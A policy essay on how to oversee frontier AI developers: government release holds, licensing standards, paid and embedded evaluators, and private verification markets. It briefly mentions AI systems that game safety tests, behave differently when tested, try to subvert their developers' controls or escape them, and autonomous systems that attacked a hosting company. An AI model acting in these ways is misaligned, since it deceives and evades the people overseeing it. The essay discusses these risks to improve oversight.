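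Two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first gave access to about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests.

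In early July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release its model, and the company scheduled the public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Formally, then, the delay was OpenAI's own decision, but OpenAI wrote that it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

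### A license without a licensing law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it considers the informal version worse in some ways. A licensing law would require officials to publish their reasoning and let companies appeal. In 2026, developers did not know what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

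The government had a serious reason for acting. If a new model finds vulnerabilities faster than defenders can repair them, delaying it by a few weeks may prevent real damage, and a detailed public explanation could help attackers. But the government can keep the details from attackers and still explain them to a judge.

Without a stated standard, outsiders who saw only the June letter's effects also could not tell whether it was a sound warning, an honest mistake or the result of a grudge. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and some observers suspected that the June order was another attack on the company. In August, a federal judge ruled that the February label was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's insistence on limits to military use of its models, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). The ruling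 does not show that Commerce had the same motive.

Axios reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had secured the clause against licensing because he feared that the biggest developers would capture a licensing body. Yet the government could still refuse by using a law written for other purposes. A designer who wants to deny officials a licensing power therefore has to limit their existing powers too. By September, the White House had announced that it had finished its framework for covered models but had not disclosed its contents. A Senate bill by Mark Warner would make NSA review mandatory.

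### What needs a license

A licensing law can apply to a training run, a finished model or a product. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, share an underlying model, so a license for that model would cover both, although one has far weaker safeguards. A license for each product might lapse whenever Anthropic adjusted a filter.

Carpenter and Ezell describe the problem of deciding when an updated model needs a new license, but they don't consider how an incompetent or self-interested overseer would handle it. If the definition of a new model is vague, an incompetent overseer could require an application for every update and never catch up, or license a model once and miss a dangerous change. A self-interested one could treat a friendly company's overhaul as a minor update and a rival's minor update as a new model. A fixed threshold for requiring a new license, such as the amount of computing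 power used in training, leaves less room for favoritism, though it will still catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

### The burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof matters most when the overseer knows the least, because the legislature then in effect decides every case in advance by choosing who bears it. Suppose the overseer's test reveals nothing, so that each model in the 100-model example has a 5% chance of being dangerous whatever its test result. The government can't block any model if it has to prove that the model is dangerous, and developers can't release any if they have to prove with 99% confidence that it is safe.

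Even a good test can fail to meet a demanding standard. With the competent licensor's error rates from the same example, the test flags 4.5 dangerous models and 4.75 safe ones on average. Slightly fewer than half of the flagged models are dangerous, so a court asking whether danger is more likely than not would release them all. But if releasing a dangerous model costs the public 100 units and blocking a safe one costs 2, the overseer should block a model whenever its probability of being dangerous, p, satisfies

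100p > 2(1 − p),

which means whenever p is above about 2%.

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked in October 2026, would put the burden on the government. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That wording does not require the danger to be imminent.

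Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thinks the bill reflects Anthropic's experience with a "capricious executive branch", and considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House.

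The draft would make abuse harder because Commerce could no longer use an unexplained letter to shut down the model of a company it disliked. If Anthropic was right about what weaker models could do, the Amazon report would probably not have persuaded a court.

An ignorant overseer, however, could rarely meet the draft's standard even when a model was dangerous. It would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, but according to Carpenter and Ezell, nobody has established indicators of catastrophic risk. The danger might also depend on a criminal nobody has identified yet. A captured overseer could avoid acting by never going to court. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency from suspending a model, so nobody else in the federal government could step in. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

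A legislature could instead divide the burden of proof. The developer would have to prove that it had run the required tests and that the results were within published limits, since it holds that evidence. An overseer that wanted to refuse for any other reason would have to prove its case. An ignorant overseer could still enforce the published limits, and the need to prove other objections would stop a corrupt one from continually inventing them. The scheme depends on whoever sets the limits. If they only compare each model with models already available, developers could make models very dangerous through a series of small steps, each of them acceptable.

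### Visible and invisible mistakes

Even a well-informed overseer may refuse too often, because mistaken refusals are harder to detect than mistaken approvals. If criminals use an approved model to shut down a hospital, reporters can find out who approved it. But when an overseer refuses a model that would have helped chemists discover a drug, nobody gets to use the model, so no one, including the patients who needed the drug, learns that the refusal was a mistake.

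The withdrawal of Fable was unusual because people had already used the model for three days and knew what they had lost. If Commerce had stopped it before release, only Anthropic and its testers would have known what was lost. Regulators may also fear visible mistakes less in AI than in medicine, because investigators may not be able to tell which model a hacker used.

A legislature can make false refusals easier to see by requiring the overseer to publish how many models it refuses or delays, and for how long. It could also let vetted researchers use some refused models under supervision. If they found nothing dangerous after a year, the overseer would have evidence that its standard was too strict.

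### When the overseer does not decide

Delay is safest for an official who fears blame, because she has neither approved a dangerous model nor refused a safe one. A licensing law therefore needs a rule for applications still pending at the deadline.

If an overseer's silence counts as approval, an overwhelmed overseer will let models through before it has understood them, and a captured one can approve them without signing anything. If silence counts as refusal, models stay blocked when the overseer doesn't understand them, and a corrupt official can demand favors for starting a review. The June 12 letter made refusal the default, since the models stayed under control until Lutnick withdrew it. Anthropic's draft makes approval the default, because a model stays available unless a court blocks it.

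The better default depends partly on whether the developer can take the model back. Anthropic was able to shut off Fable the night it received the letter because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. It could not have recalled a model that people had downloaded. Approval by default is therefore less risky for a model that stays on the developer's servers, although attackers could still do permanent damage before anyone switched it off. Refusal is the safer default for a downloadable model with dangerous abilities.

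Another option is to allow a limited release when the deadline passes. GPT-5.6 went to about 20 partners while testing continued, and an overseer that knows little could learn from such use. But early access to a powerful model is valuable, and an official who approves each customer can favor friends. The legislature should set the criteria for early users in advance and give the official no say over individual customers.

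### Who hears appeals

Usually only a refused developer appeals. A developer that gets its license has no complaint, and anyone its model later harms would not have known to object when it was approved. An official who wants to avoid losing in court therefore has a reason to approve applications. This may offset her fear of being blamed for harm or, if she is captured by the industry, give her an excuse to approve. To balance this, a legislature could let state attorneys general or a public advocate challenge approvals. Giving rival companies the same right would encourage them to use it to delay competitors.

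Judges can check whether officials followed the law and whether their stated reasons were genuine, even if they understand a model's test results no better than an ignorant overseer does. In the supply chain case, the judge did not need to measure any model's abilities to find that the Pentagon had misread the statute and skipped required procedures.

That ruling came about six months after the Pentagon's designation, but the dispute over Fable lasted less than three weeks, so ordinary litigation would have been too slow to help Anthropic's customers. A licensing law could give a small panel with security clearances a few days to review an emergency refusal, and make the refusal expire unless the panel upholds it. The overseer would have to give the panel written reasons on the day it acted, including any it wanted to keep from the public. This would force a self-interested overseer to commit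 to a reason before it knew which excuse would work, though an honest but ignorant one might still persuade the panel to uphold a mistake.

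## Evaluation mandates: choosing, paying and rechecking the evaluators

A legislature that does not trust an overseer with a veto can still require somebody to test developers' models or audit their safety practices. It then has to decide who picks the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, who may edit or delay the report, and who rechecks the work. A law can get some of these decisions right and others wrong, though people often discuss them as a single question of independence. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission for access. New York City's law on hiring software requires an independent bias audit but lets employers pick and pay the auditor.

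### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on picking and paying evaluators comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

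Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could not pay more for a favorable report or withhold payment for an unfavorable one. Independent engineers then went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

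Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles such as soot, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the limit, a pattern that honest errors would not produce. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to report a plant as within the limit when it was actually above it. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

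The auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported much more truthfully on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. Gujarat could therefore get better reports without finding better auditors, which is the aim of a robust design. However, the experiment combined random assignment, central payment and rechecks, so we can't tell from it how well any one of them works alone.

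The argument about incentives applies fairly well to AI. A developer that picks and pays its evaluator can drop one that reports bad news, and the evaluator knows it. Rechecking applies less well because two evaluators of a frontier model may disagree about what to measure, whereas a second engineer can take a comparable reading from the same chimney.

Random assignment also works best in a large market. A Gujarati auditor who offended one plant could find work at many others, but only a few companies build frontier models. An evaluator that offends one of them may lose much of its future work, whoever makes the assignments. The plants changed their behavior because a regulator could punish them. If a law requires AI evaluations but gives nobody the power to act on the results, more honest reports might change developers' behavior less than they changed the plants'.

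### When borrowers pay for their ratings

Credit ratings show that the same conflict of interest can arise among sophisticated firms. A company that borrows by selling bonds pays an agency to grade how likely it is to repay. Investors used to pay for these grades, until Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and its rival Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974.

The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose to the level of Moody's. The increase came in bonds where the agency had more reason to please the borrower, such as those likely to bring larger fees. This is good evidence that payment affects ratings, but it doesn't prove that the higher ratings were less accurate,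 because Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before.

The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. It is harder to tell why the ratings were wrong, because the rating agencies earned fees from the banks that sold these securities and also used models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An AI evaluator could likewise flatter a client while sincerely trusting a bad test. Paying evaluators centrally would remove the reason to flatter but would not fix the test.

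### How large the penalty must be

A simple calculation shows what rechecks can achieve. Suppose a favorable report brings an evaluator $2 million in future business. An authority rechecks one report in ten, and a recheck always exposes a false one. Let P be everything the evaluator loses if it is caught, including fines and lost business. A dishonest evaluator expects to lose 0.1P, so honesty pays only if

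0.1P > $2 million,

which means P must exceed $20 million.

A small nonprofit could not pay that much. If the most it can lose is $5 million, the authority has to recheck more than 40% of its reports. Another solution is to reduce what the evaluator gains by pleasing the developer. If a third party assigns evaluators, a favorable report might still be worth $200,000 to the evaluator, perhaps because the developer could hire it for other work. A penalty of just over $2 million would then be enough, even if the authority rechecked only one report in ten.

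Real rechecks make mistakes, and the penalty has to allow for them. Let G be the gain from a false report, q the share of reports that the authority rechecks, d the chance that a recheck condemns a false report, and f the chance that it condemns an honest one. Honesty pays only if

q(d − f)P > G.

Suppose an evaluator gains $2 million (G) from a false report, one report in ten is rechecked, and the rechecker condemns 80% of false reports (d) and 30% of honest ones (f). The penalty must then exceed $40 million to deter false reports. If the rechecker decides by coin toss, d equals f and no penalty is large enough. Raising the penalty then only makes the work riskier for honest evaluators, who may leave the field. A designer who doubts the rechecker should therefore put more effort into reducing G, which requires no skill in judging models.

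### Evaluators inside the companies

G need not be money. An evaluator that takes no fee may still want to keep its access to a developer's unreleased models. That access became much more valuable in late 2026, when the two leading American developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, an arrangement called embedded evaluation.

OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who saw only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, after the attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access".

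Anthropic gave that kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to redact some sensitive information.

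METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published in November, shows how much redaction can remove. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

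Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. According to the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers could not check most of its reasons.

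METR also used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A thoroughly captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about that. But a disagreement over whether a model crossed a threshold harms a developer less than a finding that the model is unsafe, so the review does not establish how METR would behave with more at stake.

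OpenAI's terms are narrower. In November, it announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, one of the three, describes its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI agrees to.

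Apollo Research's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organizations can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

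Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. But under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can tell the public.

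Transluce, another nonprofit, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve Transluce's staff. The evaluators will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publicly report those requests and any refusals.

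The right to report refusals is worth copying into a mandate because even an evaluator that understands only half of what it sees can list the records it requested and did not get. The ban on publishing results about internal models is much riskier because nobody else learns of a danger if the board's committee is incompetent or reluctant to embarrass the company. A law could require developers to send the same unredacted report to a second recipient outside the company, although that would give another organization secrets to protect.

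OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense when a report would show criminals how to break into a system. A mandate should set a maximum delay, so that a developer can't postpone an embarrassing report by continuing to work on a fix.

The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but the price shows why a mandate should cover acquisitions as well as fees. If a favorable report raised an evaluator's chance of a $5 billion sale by one percentage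 point, it would be worth $50 million to the owners. If one report in ten were rechecked, and rechecks caught every undeserved favorable report, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter them. A law could instead bar developers from buying their evaluators for several years.

How to pay evaluators is still an unsolved problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) estimates that each company will invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A legislature could do this by charging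 every frontier developer a fixed levy and letting someone other than the developers choose who receives the money. This would resemble Gujarat's central fund.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's essay proposing embedded evaluators cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. American supervisors of the largest banks have done this for years, and their record before the 2008 crisis was poor.

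In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. CU Times (2014) recounts that some supervisors had offices inside major banks but lacked the initiative to act on what they saw there. Examiners were demoralized when a bank complained about them and their managers did not back them. Many were reluctant to press banks to change, which some interviewees blamed partly on a lack of seniority and training.

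Beim also found that the New York Fed's internal procedures weakened its findings. According to Common Dreams (2014), managers sought consensus and sent findings through several layers of review, and examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting a superior. Secrecy gave gatekeepers more power, which they used to protect the banks. One supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture. Five years later, partly in response to new press revelations about the New York Fed, the law professor Robert Hockett testified at a Senate hearing about possible failures to carry out the recommendations of Beim and others (Hockett, 2014).

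These examiners had advantages that METR lacks. A bank could not send them away, and the government could order the bank to change its practices. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. If examiners with legal powers deferred to the banks they worked in, evaluators who work at an AI company only with its permission may defer even more.

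METR has one advantage over the examiners, whose findings were confidential. It publishes its conclusions, so its managers would find it harder to water down a warning without outsiders noticing, though this protection weakens as more is redacted.

Beim's findings suggest several additions to an AI mandate. The law could give evaluators a right of access that a developer cannot withdraw after a bad report, and let individual evaluators attach dissents that managers may not edit. It could also require evaluators to rotate between developers every few years, before they start to share a developer's outlook. Rotation has a drawback when expertise is scarce, because a newcomer may need months to understand how a company trains its models. Replacing only a few members of a team at a time could reduce this problem.

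### When nobody knows the right test

These safeguards work only if an honest evaluator can find out something useful. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI. Auditors check claims against a standard, but developers do not make standardized claims about this risk, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behavior, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

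METR's work at Anthropic shows how much room this leaves for judgment. METR's central estimate was that the company's scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR published these alternatives, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have published only the figure its client preferred, and a rechecker would have had trouble proving that figure wrong.

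Rechecks therefore give less protection against dishonest evaluators when even experts cannot agree on the right answer, because the difference between d and f in the recheck formula shrinks. Gujarat's rechecks worked because engineers knew how to measure soot. For the hardest questions about AI, requiring evaluators to publish their methods and data, so that others can find mistakes later, might work better than penalizing them for wrong conclusions. Cotra also favors transparent evidence, arguing that safety standards cannot develop if they rest on judgments nobody else can examine.

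A mandate can also include questions that an evaluator with modest skills can answer, such as whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, whether it changed the model afterward, and whether it reported every serious incident. Deciding whether a new model might deceive its developer takes much deeper expertise. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

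Evaluators can make some tests harder to game by hiding the questions. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the model's inner workings. This protects a good test from a dishonest developer and the developer's secrets from a dishonest evaluator. It does not fix badly chosen questions, and secrecy makes them harder for outsiders to criticize. The evaluator could publish the questions once it stops using them.

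### Auditing the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for a profession of AI evaluators. It proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions.

The plan grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet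 carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

This scale would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. However, it mostly addresses deception by the developer, and an auditor with excellent access can still lie or misunderstand what it finds. To address that danger, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and would standardize the terms of engagement so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before taking the new job. The plan also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of its contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have both relevant experience and an interest in a larger market for audits.

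Two of the plan's proposals should help even if auditors are not very good. First, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer held. An outdated report could then do less harm, if someone notices the change. Second, auditors would give their unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so a manager could not easily hide bad news.

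For rechecks, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The new body would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Losing accreditation could hurt a small evaluator more than any fine it could afford, so the threat might solve part of the problem in the recheck calculation.

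The accounting board's history shows how such a body can fail. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after obtaining confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came through people KPMG had hired from the board. In the calculation, an evaluator that knows which reports the authority will recheck can lie in all the others without risking the penalty, however large it is.

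An AI recheck could guard against this by selecting reports at random only after the evaluators had submitted them. Evaluators would also have to deposit their test records with a third party when they submitted their reports, so they could not change the records later. These precautions require no expertise in AI, but they require a custodian who will not leak or alter the records. A legislature could require evaluators to deposit copies with two custodians, which would make tampering easier to detect but leaks somewhat more likely.

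## Licensed private verifiers that compete for developers' business

Under some proposals, private bodies would decide much of what safe AI development requires, check that developers comply, and compete for their business. American bills call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO). Supporters hope that these competing bodies will know more than a government agency, while critics expect developers to hire the least demanding one.

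### How a regulatory market works

The best-known version of this scheme is in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

One example concerns the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company, called an independent verification organization (IVO). It also states the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. A panel of experts examines the companies that apply and licenses those whose methods can achieve that outcome. Developers choose which IVO to hire and pay, and they can switch. The government keeps checking the results and can suspend or revoke a license. In theory, IVOs compete on cost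 and efficiency but not on safety, because an IVO that misses the required outcome loses its license.

This means the government doesn't need to know which tests to run, how to build them, or how to revise them when models change. It still has to know what outcome it wants and whether the IVOs are achieving it. It could count accidents for self-driving cars, but a year without a biological attack could mean either that the IVOs did well or that nobody tried. Hadfield and Clark leave the expert panel to define "high confidence", so the panel faces much of the same problem. They accept that governments would still need to recruit more technical staff.

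The government must also keep the market competitive, perhaps by limiting each IVO's market share. Hadfield and Clark concede that an industry of two or three companies would struggle to support competing IVOs. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which is uncomfortably close to that number.

### Two cases against leaving it to an agency

Hadfield and Clark think that governments are too slow to turn general laws into technical requirements, and that industry bodies are quicker but make value judgments they weren't elected to make. In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the goals, and the prospect of profit would draw engineers and investors into developing better ways to check AI.

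In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball starts from public choice economics, which studies officials and lobbyists as people with their own interests. He worries that groups other than AI developers could also capture a regulator. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and journalists, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review anything an AI produces in their field. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. He also asks why people who distrust other monopolies assume that regulation must be a monopoly.

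Ball's scheme is voluntary. A developer that earns an IVO's certificate is protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. The IVO audits the developer every year. A government commission licenses the IVOs but has no broad power to write rules, which gives interest groups less to lobby it for.

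Both proposals address capture of the IVOs. Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on government monitoring. They expect this to be easier than regulating developers directly, since a government might oversee five or ten IVOs instead of a thousand companies, and IVOs would have reason to expose rivals that cheat. But they say their model cannot supply the political will to regulate. Ball suggests making IVO staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry. He also proposes that if the commission revokes an IVO's license, every developer that IVO certified should lose its shield, which gives careful developers a reason to avoid IVOs with reckless clients.

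The collective penalty works only if developers expect the commission to use it. Suppose the shield is worth $100 million a year to a developer, and a lenient IVO would save it $10 million a year. The developer will choose the lenient IVO if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is below 10%. The penalty's harshness also gives the commission a reason not to use it. If one IVO had certified most frontier developers, revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and all of its clients would lobby against revocation. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. They agreed not to take the firm to trial if it met certain conditions, and observers widely attributed this to fear of leaving only three large accounting firms. A commission would need smaller penalties that it would be willing to use, such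 as fining a lax IVO or barring it from taking new clients.

### Paying IVOs to look for trouble

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study how a government should pay IVOs. Players in such models mostly copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new.

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 IVOs. Companies race to bring a new AI capability to market, and skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. Each IVO decides whether to invest in good detection tools, which cost 1 unit of profit. In the main example, an IVO with good tools catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and an IVO without them never does. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see whether their IVO has good tools before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and adaptive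 companies are safe only when the IVO has good tools.

Paying every IVO the same amount gives them no reason to invest in good tools, because careless IVOs collect it too. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails. When an IVO spends 1 unit on good tools, the adaptive companies start behaving well, so it has nothing to catch and earns no bounty, while a careless IVO has spent nothing. IVOs therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

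Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead, where the government pays every IVO but takes the payment back from any that failed to catch an unsafe company. The table shows an IVO's profit under each scheme when the government pays 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
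| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Adaptive | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, good tools are never profitable for a verifier. Under vigilant incentives, they are profitable when companies are adaptive, because the verifier then earns its fee by deterring unsafe conduct. They are not profitable when companies are always safe, so verifiers can grow complacent after a period of safe conduct, and unsafe conduct can return.

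Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that has equally good tools, and found that the government regulator deterred more unsafe conduct. They still preferred the market, because the government regulator also slowed companies when the risks were low enough that society would want them to hurry, whereas IVOs tended to give up in those cases. But they found that such overregulation matters little when a disaster would do enough harm to outsiders. Their argument for private over public regulators is therefore weakest for catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for overseeing frontier AI.

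The model leaves out capture, though Bova and colleagues discuss it and warn that a captured market could be worse than none, because it would reassure people who might otherwise act. The model also assigns companies to IVOs, so no company can shop for a lenient one, and it assumes that the government always finds out when an IVO has missed something.

A little algebra can relax these assumptions. Let g be the government's payment, v the chance that it discovers an IVO's failure, and b the value of any favor that a developer gives a careless IVO, such as future business. Facing adaptive companies, an IVO with good tools earns g − 1, and a careless one earns g(1 − v) + b on average. Good tools pay only if

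gv > 1 + b.

Even if the developer offers no favors, a payment of 1.2 works only if the government discovers more than five out of six failures. If it discovers half of them and the developer's favor is worth 1 unit, the payment must exceed 4. If it discovers none, no payment is large enough. Vigilant incentives therefore work only if the government can detect unsafe conduct that the hired experts missed.

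### When the IVO is lax, and when the licensing authority is

Suppose first that one IVO is lax and the licensing authority is competent. Developers gradually move to the lax IVO because complying with its requirements costs them less. If the harm is common, such as fraud committed with the help of AI, the authority will see more of it among that IVO's clients and can revoke the license. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, the authority has to judge the IVO's methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

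The damage in the meantime depends on the certificate's legal effect. Under Ball's shield, a certificate from a lax IVO blocks lawsuits that might have made the developer careful, so the public could end up worse off than with no regime. If a certificate only counts as evidence in court, a victim's lawyer can still challenge it.

A lax authority is worse, because honest IVOs then lose clients to lenient rivals until they lower their standards or close, much as strict bank supervisors have lost banks to more lenient ones. A market with ten IVOs can look polycentric and still depend on a single authority. One partial remedy is to assign IVOs to developers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors. The honest IVOs would keep their clients, but developers could no longer reward an IVO for being cheaper or better.

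Europe has used a similar system for medical devices since the 1990s. Governments authorize private certifiers, called notified bodies, to check devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer picks and pays its notified body, which may be in another country.

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. Its notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. The European Court of Justice recorded that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

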